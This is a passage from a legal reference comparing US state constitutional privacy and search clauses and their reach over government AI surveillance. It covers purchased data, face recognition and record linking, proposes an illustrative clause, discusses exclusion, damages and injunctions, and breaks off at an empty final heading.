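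Linking records is harder still. James distinguished *State v. Meredith* (2004), in which the court let the Forest Service put a transmitter on its own truck and follow an employee who was setting fires. An agency would probably argue that it owns its databases just as the Forest Service owned the truck.

### California and Florida

Californians added privacy to their constitution's list of inalienable rights in November 1972, a few months after Alaska and Montana adopted their clauses. Supporters warned in the ballot argument that computerised records could produce "cradle-to-grave" profiles of every American, which is close to describing how AI can link records. The clause looked strong at first. In *White v. Davis* (1975), the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit under it against police who had sent undercover officers into university classes to report on what people said.

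In search cases, however, California's courts have read the clause no more broadly than the Fourth Amendment. The state Supreme Court took that position in *People v. Crowson* (1983), where police had secretly recorded two suspects talking in a patrol car, and repeated it in *In re York* (1995).

California's judges did not always follow federal law. They protected bank records under the state's ordinary search clause in *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), two years before *Miller*, and Maassen cited California in *McKelvey* for its stricter rule on aerial surveillance. But in 1982 voters approved a crime measure that, as the state's Supreme Court interpreted it, prevented judges from excluding relevant evidence from criminal trials unless federal law required it. After that, defendants had little reason to ask for a broader reading, since winning would not keep the evidence out.

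Florida's search clause has named "interception of private communications by any means" since 1968, and in 1980 voters added a separate right to be free from government intrusion into private life. In *State v. Sarmiento* (1981), the Florida Supreme Court relied on the search clause to require a warrant before an undercover officer could transmit a conversation from inside a suspect's home. In 1982 voters required courts to interpret the search clause in conformity with the Fourth Amendment as the U.S. Supreme Court interprets it. When the same issue returned in *State v. Hume* (1987), the court allowed the transmission without a warrant. It held that the 1980 privacy right did not require a different result, particularly since voters had adopted the conformity requirement later.

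Florida's judges can still act where the U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled. In *Tracey v. State* (2014), four years before *Carpenter*, they held under the Fourth Amendment that police need a warrant to track a phone in real time. The conformity clause would not stop them from reaching a similar conclusion about purchased data or live face recognition. But a later federal decision could undo such a ruling, and Floridians would have no state rule to protect them.

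### Judges or wording?

| State | What the text protects | Names a technology or its products? | Reading in search cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon | Persons, houses, papers, effects | No | Independent; browsing logs protected |
| Washington | Private affairs | No | Independent; bank records and texts protected |
| Alaska | Search clause and privacy right | No | Independent; zoom-lens flights restricted |
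| Montana before 2022 | Search clause and privacy right | No | Independent; secret recording restricted |
| California | Search clause and privacy right | No | Privacy right adds nothing |
| Florida | Search clause and privacy right | Yes, intercepted communications | Follows the U.S. Supreme Court |
| Missouri | Search clause | Yes, electronic data | Adds nothing measurable, according to *Charter* |

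A court's habit of reading its state constitution independently of federal law predicts these results better than how specific the text is. Oregon is the best evidence, because its clause is nearly identical to the federal one, yet its court protected browsing on a public network. Montana and Florida also support this. Courts in both states considered agents who wore hidden transmitters in suspects' homes. Montana now requires a warrant under its general clause, but Florida does not, even though its clause mentions intercepted communications.

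But the habit of reading state clauses independently comes partly from their text. Judges in Alaska and Montana cite their states' explicit privacy rights as a reason to go further than federal law. Florida's court was reading its clause independently until one sentence in the state constitution specified whose decisions judges must follow. That sentence changed outcomes more clearly than any reference to data or communications in these seven states, though it named no technology. A drafter could instead instruct judges to interpret the state's clause independently.

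The comparison has serious weaknesses. It rests on about a dozen decisions, and the famous ones tend to be those that went beyond federal law, so it probably makes independent courts look bolder than they usually are. The states also differ in their statutes, politics and methods of choosing judges. In Gonzalez, for example, the court relied on Washington's strict law against intercepting private communications and on telegram protections older than the state.

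Some state courts may have been willing to read rights broadly before their states adopted privacy clauses. In *Baker v. City of Fairbanks* (1970), two years before Alaska's privacy amendment, the state's supreme court said it was free to develop rights beyond the federal ones. In *State v. Brecht* (1971), a year before the convention that wrote Montana's privacy clause, that state's supreme court excluded a phone conversation overheard by a private person on privacy grounds. The same public attitudes may have produced both the judges and the clauses. If so, another state would not get the same results by copying the clause.

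These cases also don't show what explicit references to technology would add in a state whose judges already interpret its constitution independently. Such wording could settle whether data counts as a protected thing, which Washington and Oregon had to decide case by case. It could also give judges a reason to limit protection to the listed items, as Montana's judges limited it to the concerns of 1972. Apart from *McKinney*, the cases are about how police obtained information. None of these courts has yet decided what a government may use a model to infer from records it already has.

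## Choosing the words: what is protected, from which acts, by what standard

Judges' habits explain much of what happened to the older clauses, but a drafter controls only the words. The drafter's main decisions are what to protect, which government acts to restrict, and what officials must show before they act. The four recent amendments differ on these points and leave some of them open.

### "Electronic data" or "personal information"

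Missouri, Michigan and Montana protect "electronic data", a category defined by format, so a judge in those states does not have to ask whether a laptop's contents are private before treating them as protected. This wording adds less than it seems to for people's own devices. Jackson, Baker and Siracuse (2020), in *Ballot Proposal 20-2*, an analysis for Michigan's Senate Fiscal Agency, point out that the Michigan Court of Appeals had already held in 2014 that a computer storing personal information was an "effect" under the Fourth Amendment and a "possession" under the state clause. The new words therefore matter mainly for data that someone else holds.

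A clause that names a format, such as electronic data, also leaves things out. When New Hampshire senators considered Article 2-b, Dan McGuire of the NH Liberty Alliance gave the example of a coffee cup thrown away at Starbucks, which police can pick up and test for DNA without a warrant. The saliva on the cup is not electronic data, though the genetic profile a laboratory makes from it is. Under a clause like Missouri's, a lawyer would have to argue that protection begins when the laboratory makes the profile, and that the profile belongs to the person who drank the coffee even though the police paid for it.

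Scherr and Kurk wanted to avoid such arguments by protecting information itself, wherever it is. They considered two official definitions of personal information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition covers anything that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as biometric records, and anything "linked or linkable" to a person, such as medical or employment details. The definition in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and mentions location data and online identifiers. Scherr and Kurk's own examples include library loans, streaming choices and the data a car generates. They treat "private" information as a separate category, for information that is not personal on its face but that a statute, regulation or other rule has made private.

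None of this is in the article. The law professor John Greabe, interviewed the week before the vote for New Hampshire Public Radio's *Ballot Question 2*, called the language "intentionally abstract" and expected courts to work out case by case what counts as information. State Representative Horrigan thought the definition of privacy "weak and incomplete", according to Causes' *New Hampshire Could Add a Constitutional "Right to Live Free"*. Scherr thought amendments "act as statements of principle" and need not go into detail. Tradition supports him, since the Fourth Amendment does not define "effects" either. But nothing in the article prevents a judge from adopting a narrow definition, and few voters can have known which definitions the drafters had consulted.

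The New Hampshire Legislature's *House Bill 522-FN* (2025), as amended by the House, would add a statutory definition of personal information that includes location information, facial photographs and DNA data. But it excludes information "available to the public", a category for things in which a person "could not have a reasonable expectation of privacy". That would bring back the *Katz* test that Kurk campaigned against, and would probably leave faces seen in the street unprotected. The bill's restrictions also apply only to data from phone companies, banks, social media services and similar providers, so they would not cover data from a broker that has no dealings with the individual. If a drafter leaves the key term undefined, someone will probably define it later, perhaps using a test the drafter meant to avoid.

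### Data about a person that a company holds

Missouri and Montana protect people in "their" data, and Michigan protects the data "of every person". Under either wording, the data must in some sense belong to the person who complains.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* opinions suggest which company records would qualify. Kagan considered Location History more the user's own than the phone-company records in *Carpenter*, because users consult it as a personal journal, while most people don't know the phone company's records exist. She compared it to the emails, photographs and calendars that people store on Google's servers. Gorsuch noted that Google's agreement called the records "your" information. He thought a person could have a Fourth Amendment claim without complete ownership, just as someone who gives car keys to a valet still owns the car. He also cited Virginia and Texas statutes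 that treat computer data as property.

Conversations with a chatbot would probably qualify too, because users write them and can usually delete them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* identifies two emerging issues, chatbot histories and license plate readers that use AI. A plate reader's log of sightings or an advertising profile would probably not qualify, because the person it describes cannot edit or delete it and may not know about it. Words like "their" therefore protect the records people write themselves, but give little protection to the records others compile about them, which government AI surveillance mostly relies on.

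Article 2-b does not put "their" before "private or personal information". Read literally, it might let one person object to an intrusion into another's information, though nobody seems to have argued this. A drafter could avoid both problems by protecting "information about a person, whoever holds it". But that phrase would cover a payroll file, a police report and a neighbour's memory, so the drafter would have to limit the clause by restricting only certain acts.

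### Faces, gait and movements in public

Kurk, who sponsored New Hampshire's amendment, wanted the right to apply outdoors. In *On Election Day, the Voters of New Hampshire Can Protect Their Privacy*, Kurk (2018) warned that officials could spy on people on public sidewalks, roads and parks. Scherr and Kurk count a digital representation of a face as personal information and therefore consider collecting one an intrusion, though they accept that some uses might survive court review.

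A challenger relying on "electronic data" would have a harder time. The camera's image is electronic data, but the police made it, so it is hard to call it the passer-by's. A drafter could list what is covered, as the Massachusetts petition did with photographs and gait recognition. That helps with the listed items, but a government lawyer will argue that anything left out, such as recognising people by their voices, is not covered.

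It may be better for a constitution to restrict what machines do with faces than to make faces private. People expect to be seen on the street, and if every face were private, it would be hard to explain why police officers may look at people. A rule against identifying everyone who walks past a camera is much easier to defend, and the same wording would cover faces, gait and voices without naming them.

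### What "access" does in the three search clauses

None of the three search clauses forbids officials to access data without a warrant, although all three contain the word "access". The Missouri Constitution's *Unreasonable search and seizure prohibited*, the Michigan Constitution's *Searches and seizures* and the Montana Constitution's *Searches and seizures* (2023) protect people from "unreasonable searches and seizures". The word "access" appears only in the part about warrants, which forbids judges to issue a warrant to access data unless it meets certain conditions.

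Such a rule controls when a judge may issue a warrant but does not determine when an officer needs one. Similarly, a law requiring an eye test for a driving licence does not forbid driving without a licence; another law has to do that.

Courts usually require a warrant because of how they read "unreasonable", but they decide whether a search or seizure was unreasonable only after finding that one took place. If buying location data is not a search, a Missouri officer who buys it without a warrant has accessed electronic data but has not violated the clause.

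A challenger could reasonably reply that the warrant provisions mention searching places, seizing people or things, and accessing data, which suggests that accessing data is the equivalent of searching a house. It would also be odd to set conditions for a warrant that officers never need. A court that reads its constitution independently might accept this argument, but the judges in *Charter* noticed Missouri's warrant language and still found the clause no stricter in any measurable way.

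Michigan's ballot summary described a warrant rule, as did the title of the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution G* (2020), which describes an amendment "to require the government to obtain a search warrant" before accessing data. Neither the summary nor the title is part of the constitution. A prosecutor could also cite the summary's qualification, which the House Fiscal Agency reproduced, that the warrant rule would apply "under the same conditions" as for a house. Police may enter a house without a warrant if the owner agrees or if someone inside is in danger.

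Michigan's legislators could have put the promise into the constitution by adding one sentence to the resolution: "No public body may access a person's electronic data without a warrant." Without that sentence, they approved the resolution unanimously and did not have to decide whether they wanted the rule or what exceptions it would need.

In Montana, the sponsor, Bogner, said that government "should need a warrant before accessing or gathering" electronic data, as quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center, but the constitutional text contains no such requirement and doesn't mention gathering. In the ballot statement, the Montana Secretary of State more accurately promised voters only protection from unreasonable searches and seizures.

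The title of the New Hampshire Legislature's *Constitutional Amendment Concurrent Resolution 16* (2018) also doesn't match the article it proposes. The title describes a right "to live free of governmental intrusion" but omits the words about information that limit the article. Opponents who feared a general privacy right could have quoted the title. A drafter should write the title and ballot summary last and check each claim in them against the operative words.

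Missouri also requires a warrant to describe the data, and Montana does not. Suppose that police want six months of messages from a suspect's phone. A Missouri warrant has to describe the messages, but a Montana warrant that described only the phone would satisfy the words of the state clause, because a phone is a "thing". According to the Tenth Amendment Center, Montana's drafters modelled their wording on Missouri's, so they had seen the phrase that their clause omits. The Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement still applies in Montana, which reduces the effect of the omission.

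### Search, purchase, linking and inference

A drafter who wants to restrict more than searches has to name the other acts. Officers and judges know the word "search," but courts disagree about what it means in a database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026) introduces an article by Kerr on how much of a search occurs when an agent runs a filter through a massive database. Geofence warrants and requests for everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine both raise this issue. If every record the filter checks counts, one query could be a search of millions of people. If only the results count, the first step in Chatrie's case was a search of 19 people.

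"Seizure" is no clearer. It traditionally means interfering with someone's possession of a thing, and copying a file leaves the owner with the original. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), which Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*, Colorado's highest court nevertheless found that police had meaningfully interfered with a man's interest in his search history by copying it.

Listing "access" among the restricted acts would cover purchases of data. But it would not cover data that a town collects itself, because a camera that photographs a street creates data rather than accessing it. The term is also too broad, since a clerk who opens a file has accessed it.

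The text needs to name purchases of data explicitly because judges may follow Kerr and leave them unrestricted. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, objects that Kerr overlooks uses of surveillance outside criminal investigations and uses that police tend to hide from judges. A drafter therefore has reason to write a rule that applies even when no one is prosecuted.

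New Hampshire's drafters thought most carefully about linking. They count keeping and using information as intrusions, and they illustrate both with a case from San Francisco. A woman who reported a sexual assault gave police a DNA sample to help identify her attacker. Police later used her DNA to connect her with a property crime, but the district attorney dropped the charges, citing the Fourth Amendment. A rule that covered only collection would not have helped her, because she had agreed to give the sample. In the drafters' view, the police would have needed her consent for the second use, and they should not have kept her profile after the first.

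But this reading depends on one word, "intrusion", and the drafters' full explanation appeared seven years after the vote. A judge could reasonably doubt that an agency intrudes on anything by keeping a file it lawfully holds. The clause would have removed that doubt if it had listed the acts it covers, including keeping information.

Inference is the hardest act to word. *From Data to Decisions* (2026) argues that AI inferences should count as "effects" under the Fourth Amendment, and proposes a framework for government acquisition of detailed behavioural data and model outputs. Treating inferences as effects would fit the existing list of protected things, but it is strange to call an agency's guess about a person that person's property, especially if the guess is wrong. A clause could avoid the question of ownership by restricting the act of inferring, but it would need some limit, because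 detectives routinely infer things about people. One possible limit is "by automated means". This is safer than "artificial intelligence", since an agency can claim that the AI did only the clerical part.

### Unreasonable, warrant or compelling interest

The familiar standard is "unreasonable", which lets judges weigh one kind of surveillance against another and applies to programmes that have nothing to do with crime. In a lockstep state it also brings in every federal exception. Jackson and colleagues list eleven, including school searches and random drug testing. The government would defend cameras on public streets with the plain-view exception, or at least its reasoning.

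A rule that always requires a warrant is much easier for an officer to follow, but it suits only some kinds of surveillance. A judge issues a search warrant on probable cause, usually to find evidence of a crime. A housing authority that monitors noise in its apartments has no crime to describe. Live face recognition could never satisfy the rule, since no judge could find probable cause for everyone who will walk past a camera next week. A drafter who wants to prohibit live face recognition should write an explicit ban, so that voters know what they are approving.

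The compelling-interest test suits programmes better because a court can ask whether the government needs the whole system. Its strength depends on how judges interpret "necessary". Scherr and Kurk now argue for strict scrutiny, but in 2018 Kurk described a milder burden to voters, one that was not "insurmountable" and would usually work as a "speed bump". A drafter can reduce the risk of a weak reading by writing the test into the text, as Montana did in its 1972 privacy right.

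New Hampshire's article has no standard at all. Just after the vote, The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.H. Constitution Now Protects "Right to Live Free from Governmental Intrusion"* asked readers what it meant. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, offered five possibilities:

- The government can never search private or personal information, even with a warrant.
- It needs a warrant and probable cause.
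- It needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method.
- Traditional intrusions remain lawful, but new ones do not.
- Voters have left it to the courts to devise a workable test.

He also asked whether the article applies when someone in a civil lawsuit uses a court's subpoena power to get an opponent's personal information.

The drafters reject a total ban, and Scherr told senators that anyone who expected one misunderstood or exaggerated the amendment. Kurk told voters that the government would need a warrant before accessing any personal information, but the 2025 article stresses that Article 2-b does not mention warrants and leaves them to the older search clause, Article 19. The drafters have consistently supported a compelling-interest test. They do not exempt traditional practices, because they want courts to take "a fresh look" at how much the government collects. Greabe's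 answer was closest to the fifth possibility, since he called Article 2-b an invitation to the courts. The drafters don't discuss civil subpoenas, though *Zarella* shows that Article 2-b can matter when a defendant rather than the state wants the records.

When a constitution states a right without qualification, it can be unclear whether routine government practices are lawful until a judge rules. BallotReady's *Question 2* cites critics quoted in the New Hampshire Union Leader, who said the amendment could stop the state from keeping data on sex offenders, reviewing building plans or checking whether drivers need corrective lenses. Greabe gave the example of a parent who objects to giving vaccination records to a school. Judges would probably uphold most of these practices, but the amendment contains no standard for doing so.

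For routine records, the drafters rely mainly on consent. They want people to opt in after explicit notice of what the government will observe, collect, keep and use, and would hold officials to those terms. They cite a 2022 law that requires New Hampshire to get explicit consent before entering someone in its immunisation registry. They also cite a rule that police who ask to search a car must tell the driver about the right to refuse.

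This works less well when a company collects the data. Scherr and Kurk accept that a company's notice and explicit consent provision may satisfy Article 2-b, so a data broker could argue that app users had already agreed. The New Hampshire Legislature's *House Bill 195-FN* (2025), which the House passed 261 to 79 and the Senate killed, would have set stricter terms. Companies would have had to ask for consent separately and clearly, and could not have made people waive the bill's protections to do business with them. But the bill would also have let companies give personal information to police on request, so refusing consent would have given people little protection from the police.

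### An illustrative clause

The following clause is this reference's own. No state has adopted or proposed it.

> Every person has a right to privacy in information about them, including information about their conduct in public, whoever holds it. No public body may do any of the following without that person's specific consent, a warrant describing the information sought and any method of selecting people from it, or a statute necessary to a compelling public interest:
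>
> (a) obtain records of such information from a private holder by demand, purchase or gift;
>
> (b) identify people or record their movements by automated means; or
>
> (c) link records about a person, or infer new facts from them, by automated means.
>
> Courts shall interpret this section independently of federal law.

The opening sentence uses "about them" so that nobody has to prove ownership, and "whoever holds it" to counter the third-party doctrine. It mentions public conduct in response to the *Knotts* argument that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy. The sentence doesn't limit the government by itself, but a court could use it to resolve doubts about the list that follows.

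"Specific consent" excludes a general agreement to an app's terms of service. A finished clause might also need House Bill 195's rule against making consent a condition of service.

The warrant has to describe "any method of selecting people" to meet Jackson's objection in *Chatrie*. The phrase would include a model's method of ranking phones.

Authorisation by statute is meant for programmes that cannot use warrants, such as a benefits agency's fraud checks. Legislators would have to approve the programme publicly, so a police department could not authorise its own, and a court could then decide whether the programme was necessary.

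Paragraph (a) explicitly covers purchases. It also covers gifts because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by giving the data away, as the restaurant did in *De Witt Simons*. It uses the word "records" because a rule about information alone would require a warrant for a neighbour's account of what happened.

Paragraph (b) applies at the moment of identification, so it would cover a face-recognition system that sends alerts and deletes everything else. Paragraph (c) separates linking, such as matching an address in a rap sheet to a target list, from inferring, such as predicting a pregnancy from prescriptions, because the two need different limits.

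The last sentence does the opposite of Florida's 1982 conformity rule. That sentence would have removed the reason Missouri's judges gave in *Charter*, though judges could still reach the federal answer by their own reasoning.

All this brings the illustrative clause to 100 words. Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Question 2, Right to Live Free from Governmental Intrusion* calculated that a tenth-grader could read that state's 47-word ballot question, while the average 2018 measure required 19 to 20 years of education. The longer clause would be much harder to explain to voters, which may reduce support for it.

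### The three designs and the five test cases

The table considers each design on its own words, so it leaves out Montana's older privacy right.

| Test case | Amended search clause | Stand-alone right | Illustrative clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Location data demanded from a company | Applies, but adds little to *Chatrie* | Applies on the drafters' account; standard unsettled | Applies; the warrant must also explain how officers will narrow the list |
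| 2. The same data bought from a broker | Uncertain: buying may not be a search, and the data may not be "theirs" | Applies if "intrusion" includes collecting | Applies; sellers may argue that a device number is not about a person |
| 3. Plate records searched across towns | Uncertain; fails in a lockstep state if federal courts side with police | Uncertain: a plate may not be personal information | Applies; also catches speed and toll cameras |
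| 4. Live face recognition | Probably fails, especially if the system keeps no record | Uncertain: a judge may see no intrusion on a public street | Applies; also catches fingerprint matching and perhaps ordinary security cameras |
| 5. Linking records already held | Fails unless a court treats a query as a new search | Applies if "intrusion" includes use | Applies; also catches the licence check at a traffic stop |

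The illustrative clause works better for limiting surveillance than for regulating ordinary police work, which it would also restrict. Under paragraph (a), a shopkeeper who offers police a video of a robbery is a private holder making a gift, so officers would need a warrant or a statute before accepting it. Under paragraph (b), police would need similar authority to run an arrested person's fingerprints through a database. That paragraph would also cover a camera in a police station corridor, which records people's movements by automated means. Paragraph (c) would be the most disruptive, because an officer who stops a car usually checks the driver's name against licence records and outstanding warrants, which is linking records by automated means.

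Legislators could authorise these practices by statute, and most would be easy to describe, but each statute would then have to meet the compelling-interest test. Judges would be very reluctant to strike down the roadside licence check. The easiest way to save it would be to hold that catching unlicensed drivers is a compelling interest and that no other method would work as well. Judges who held this would find it difficult to reject the same argument for a statewide plate-reader network. A clause that covers too much can therefore weaken the standard for the uses that worried its drafters.

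A narrower paragraph (c) could exempt only a check on one person whom an officer has already lawfully stopped or arrested. This would still allow licence checks and most fingerprint matching, but not a search of everyone's records to find a suspect. A company that sells police a large linked database would probably argue that its users also look up one person at a time, so the exemption should limit which records officers may link as well. A statute could list the permitted records in detail and would be easier to correct than constitutional text.

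## Exceptions, remedies and who is bound

The illustrative clause has no exception for emergencies. Police looking for a missing hiker could not get her location from a phone company without a warrant unless legislators had already passed a statute allowing it. The clause also gives her no remedy if police later track her out of curiosity. Missouri, Montana and New Hampshire also left exceptions and remedies out of their new texts, and Michigan's section mentions a remedy only to restrict it. Judges have to fill these gaps. Even a complete state text would not bind federal officers.

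### What happens when the text is silent

Judges create exceptions to a search clause by interpreting the word "unreasonable", and they can widen those exceptions. In Montana, a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless it fits a recognised exception, a rule that a trial judge applied in the case that led to the Montana Supreme Court's *Nickel v. Faycosh*. New Hampshire's Article 2-b does not contain the word "unreasonable", so judges there have to justify each exception afresh.

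Consent is the exception most open to abuse. In 1991 two Montana sheriff's deputies told Russell Dorwart, whom they had just jailed for drunk driving, that they were going to his house to seize property for unpaid court judgments. He told them that only the back door was unlocked and asked them not to let the cat out. The deputies took this as permission, but the Montana Supreme Court did not, according to its later ruling in *Dorwart v. Caraway* (2002).

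The federal rule lets people consent without knowing that they could refuse. New Jersey requires the state to prove that the person knew, according to a summary by the New Jersey Courts. Even there, a notice can have the same effect as consent. In *State of New Jersey vs. Mark Jacks*, judges found that jail inmates had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone calls, because a message at the start of every call warned that the jail was recording it. Prisoners have less privacy than other people, so the ruling may not extend to an app's terms of service. But Oregon's court left open whether such terms could amount to consent to a police search, and if a constitution doesn't address the question, a company's terms may end up creating the exception. A drafter can prevent this by adding that consent given to a company is not consent to a public body.

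Judges read an emergency exception into search clauses, then decide whether the facts of each case meet it. Missouri's judges accepted three killings in a day as an emergency, while New Hampshire's rejected a flight that was 56 hours away. Listing exceptions in the text is riskier, because a judge may infer that the list is complete. One solution is to let officers act first when a life is in danger and apply to a judge afterwards. The federal wiretap law gives them 48 hours to apply. A judge reviewing the search afterwards would have tested the Texas sheriff's account of why his officers searched 83,000 cameras for one woman.

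Someone who posts a photograph publicly has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it under *Katz*, so a search clause that does not address public posts leaves them open to officers and their software. Under Article 2-b the question is unsettled, because a public post may still be "personal information". The illustrative clause allows an officer to read an open page, because doing so is not a demand, a purchase or a gift, but it does not allow software to identify everyone in a set of protest photographs. A blanket exemption for public information would remove that limit, and it would suit companies like Clearview AI, which built its face-search service from photographs on open web pages.

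If the text doesn't mention administrative demands for records, courts will usually uphold them, as in *Charter*, because the recipient can challenge them before complying. But the recipient is the company, which may have no reason to object. The New Jersey Supreme Court took a middle course in *State v. Lunsford* (2016). It held that the state constitution protects phone billing records, but it let prosecutors obtain them with a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant, which is easier to get than a warrant. A drafter could also separate demands about a business from demands about its customers. A health inspector, for example, needs a restaurant's fridge temperatures but not a list of who ate there.

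### Excluding evidence, and Michigan's last sentence

The exclusionary rule bars unlawfully obtained evidence from criminal trials. Since *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the federal Constitution has required states to exclude evidence taken in violation of the Fourth Amendment, as the New Jersey Supreme Court noted in *State v. Novembrino* (1987). If officers violate only the state constitution, the state decides whether to exclude the evidence.

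After *Mapp*, a state could add to the federal remedy but not reduce it. The last sentence of Michigan's section 11 stops the section from barring from evidence drugs and weapons seized away from a home. Four decisions listed by the Michigan Legislature, one of them by the state's highest court, therefore held that sentence invalid.

The last sentence of Michigan's clause may still do harm. The courts struck it down because it conflicted with the Fourth Amendment, and a search that violates only Michigan's clause creates no such conflict. Suppose state police buy a man's location history without a warrant, and it leads them to a gun in his parked car. A judge could find that the purchase violated the 2020 amendment on electronic data but not federal law, and admit the gun because of the last sentence. Michigan's legislators could have proposed deleting that sentence when they asked voters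 to approve the amendment. Anyone amending an old clause should also repeal whatever undercuts the new words.

A drafter who wants courts to exclude illegally obtained evidence should also address the good-faith exception, which will probably defeat Chatrie's attempt to suppress the evidence against him. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to adopt the exception in *Novembrino*, and a constitution could reject it in a single clause.

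Excluding evidence helps only people whom the state prosecutes. In August 2017 Border Patrol agents stopped every southbound car on Interstate 93 at Woodstock, New Hampshire, over three days and used dogs to sniff for drugs. According to the complaint in *Drewniak v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2020), 33 people, all lawfully in the country, faced state drug charges as a result. Sixteen of them persuaded a judge to throw out the evidence, and prosecutors dropped their cases. Drivers who were not charged had also sat in long traffic jams while dogs checked their cars, but exclusion gave them no remedy.

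AI surveillance has the same problem on a larger scale, since a plate-reader network records millions of drivers to charge a few. Some systems are not meant to produce trials. ELITE, for example, leads to detention and deportation, and the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings. The tenants suing Concord's housing authority face no charges either. For these people the remedy has to be money or a court order.

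### Damages

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials for violating federal constitutional rights, but not rights under state constitutions. *Enforcing State Constitutions Through Constitutional Torts* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, counts eight states with a similar statute for their own constitutions. None of the four states with recent data amendments is among them, so their courts have had to decide whether to allow damages.

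In *Dorwart*, the Montana Supreme Court allowed claims for violations of the state constitution's privacy right, search clause and due process guarantee. The words that voters added in 2022 are in that search clause. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill 224* (1981), which would have created such a claim, had died in committee 21 years before the decision. Dorwart's federal claim over the same entry had failed because of qualified immunity, which protects officers unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Montana Supreme Court refused to apply that defence to the state claim. Montana's constitution abolishes government immunity unless two-thirds of each house of the legislature restores it.

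This matters for new technology because the first person to challenge a new surveillance tool rarely has an earlier case to cite, so qualified immunity protects officials best when the tool is newest. But Dorwart did not get his lawyers' fees, and without fees few lawyers will take a case over a privacy violation that cost the client little money.

Michigan's ruling arose from an automated system called MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. The following June it took his tax refund, although he had filed a protest. In September 2015 the agency admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. He and others sued, claiming that the agency had denied them due process.

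In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state can be liable even if its employees were not following a policy. The case did not concern section 11, but its reasoning should extend to that section because the right at issue in the case is also in the state's Declaration of Rights.

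Justice Viviano, in dissent, thought that only legislators could create such claims. Iowa's highest court allowed damages in 2017 but overruled itself in 2023. Michigan's rule could also be overruled, because the majority had a margin of only one vote.

New Hampshire's courts are more reluctant. In *Khater v. Sullivan* (2010), two people claimed that a town had refused them permits to sell vehicles because of their race. The state supreme court denied them damages because they could have appealed to the zoning board. But it repeated an earlier promise that it would "not hesitate" to create a remedy where none exists or the existing one is meaningless. Someone whom police secretly tracked and never charged would have a good argument based on that promise, though nobody seems to have made it under Article 2-b.

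Missouri offers the least prospect of damages for violations of its constitution. In *Pratt v. Helms* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri dismissed a damages claim under the state constitution, quoting state appeals courts that had found no precedent for such damages and had left the matter to legislators. The decision carries limited weight because the plaintiff had not defended the claim, but the state decisions behind it all weigh against such damages.

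| State | Damages for violating the state constitution? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | Yes, since 2022 | Not available if another remedy is adequate; decided by one vote |
| Montana | Yes, for search, privacy and due process | No lawyers' fees in *Dorwart* |
| New Hampshire | Only if no other remedy is adequate | Untested under Article 2-b |
| Missouri | No precedent | Courts are waiting for legislators |

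Most state constitutions, including Missouri's, Montana's and New Hampshire's, promise a legal remedy for injuries. Michigan's does not, yet Michigan allows damages and Missouri does not. A new clause should therefore authorise damages explicitly rather than rely on a general promise of a remedy. It should also address the amount. The Harvard chapter points out that judges struggle to define the injury from an unlawful search, let alone value it. The clause could require legislators to set a minimum sum per violation.

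### Injunctions and who may sue

An injunction orders officials to stop, which suits a continuing programme better than damages do. A person who complains only of past conduct often can't get one, because courts want evidence that it is likely to happen again. Jesse Drewniak, one of the 16 Woodstock defendants, told the federal court that he travelled to the White Mountains every summer and might meet another checkpoint. According to NHPR, the judge let his request for an injunction go ahead.

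Someone who drives past the same plate reader every morning can easily argue that the surveillance affects them. This is much harder for a person who only suspects that an agency has linked their files. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to sue because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications. State courts can be more generous. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in *Nicholson v. State* that a taxpayer could challenge a law that led directly to public spending, according to Justia's *Government & Administrative Law Opinion Summaries*. A Missouri taxpayer might challenge a law that funds a camera network on the same basis.

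The search clause of Louisiana's constitution gives "any person adversely affected" by an unlawful search or seizure "standing to raise its illegality in the appropriate court". Under federal law people can object only to violations of their own rights, but Louisiana's Supreme Court held in *State v. Owen* (1984) that the state's clause has no such limit. Someone like Shawn Hinton, whose messages police read on another person's phone, could object in Louisiana without having to prove a right in the phone. A similar clause might also have helped Charter in Missouri, where judges did not let it assert its customers' rights.

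Louisiana also allows damages for violations of its clause, as the court noted in *Dorwart*. The clause's wording needs two changes to address AI surveillance. It should replace "search or seizure" with a list of the restricted acts, so that someone can object when the government buys data or links files. It should also require officials to notify people once notice would no longer endanger an investigation, because people can't sue over surveillance they don't know about.

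### Why a state constitution does not bind federal officers

The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, including state constitutions. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not punish a Post Office driver for delivering mail without a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, a state cannot require an ICE officer to get a state warrant before using Mobile Fortify. Drewniak's complaint against the Border Patrol agents relied on the Fourth Amendment alone, although a state judge had already found that the checkpoint violated New Hampshire's constitution too. His claim for damages was weak because the Supreme Court has ruled out almost all such claims against federal officers, and the federal judge dismissed an individual agent from the case.

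The federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme (*Printz v. United States*, 1997), so a state constitution can forbid local police from running searches for ICE. A federal court order for the data would still override such a ban. A federal statute also bars states from restricting the sharing of information about a person's immigration status, though a list of licence plate sightings does not obviously count as such information.

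### When state courts admit what federal officers found

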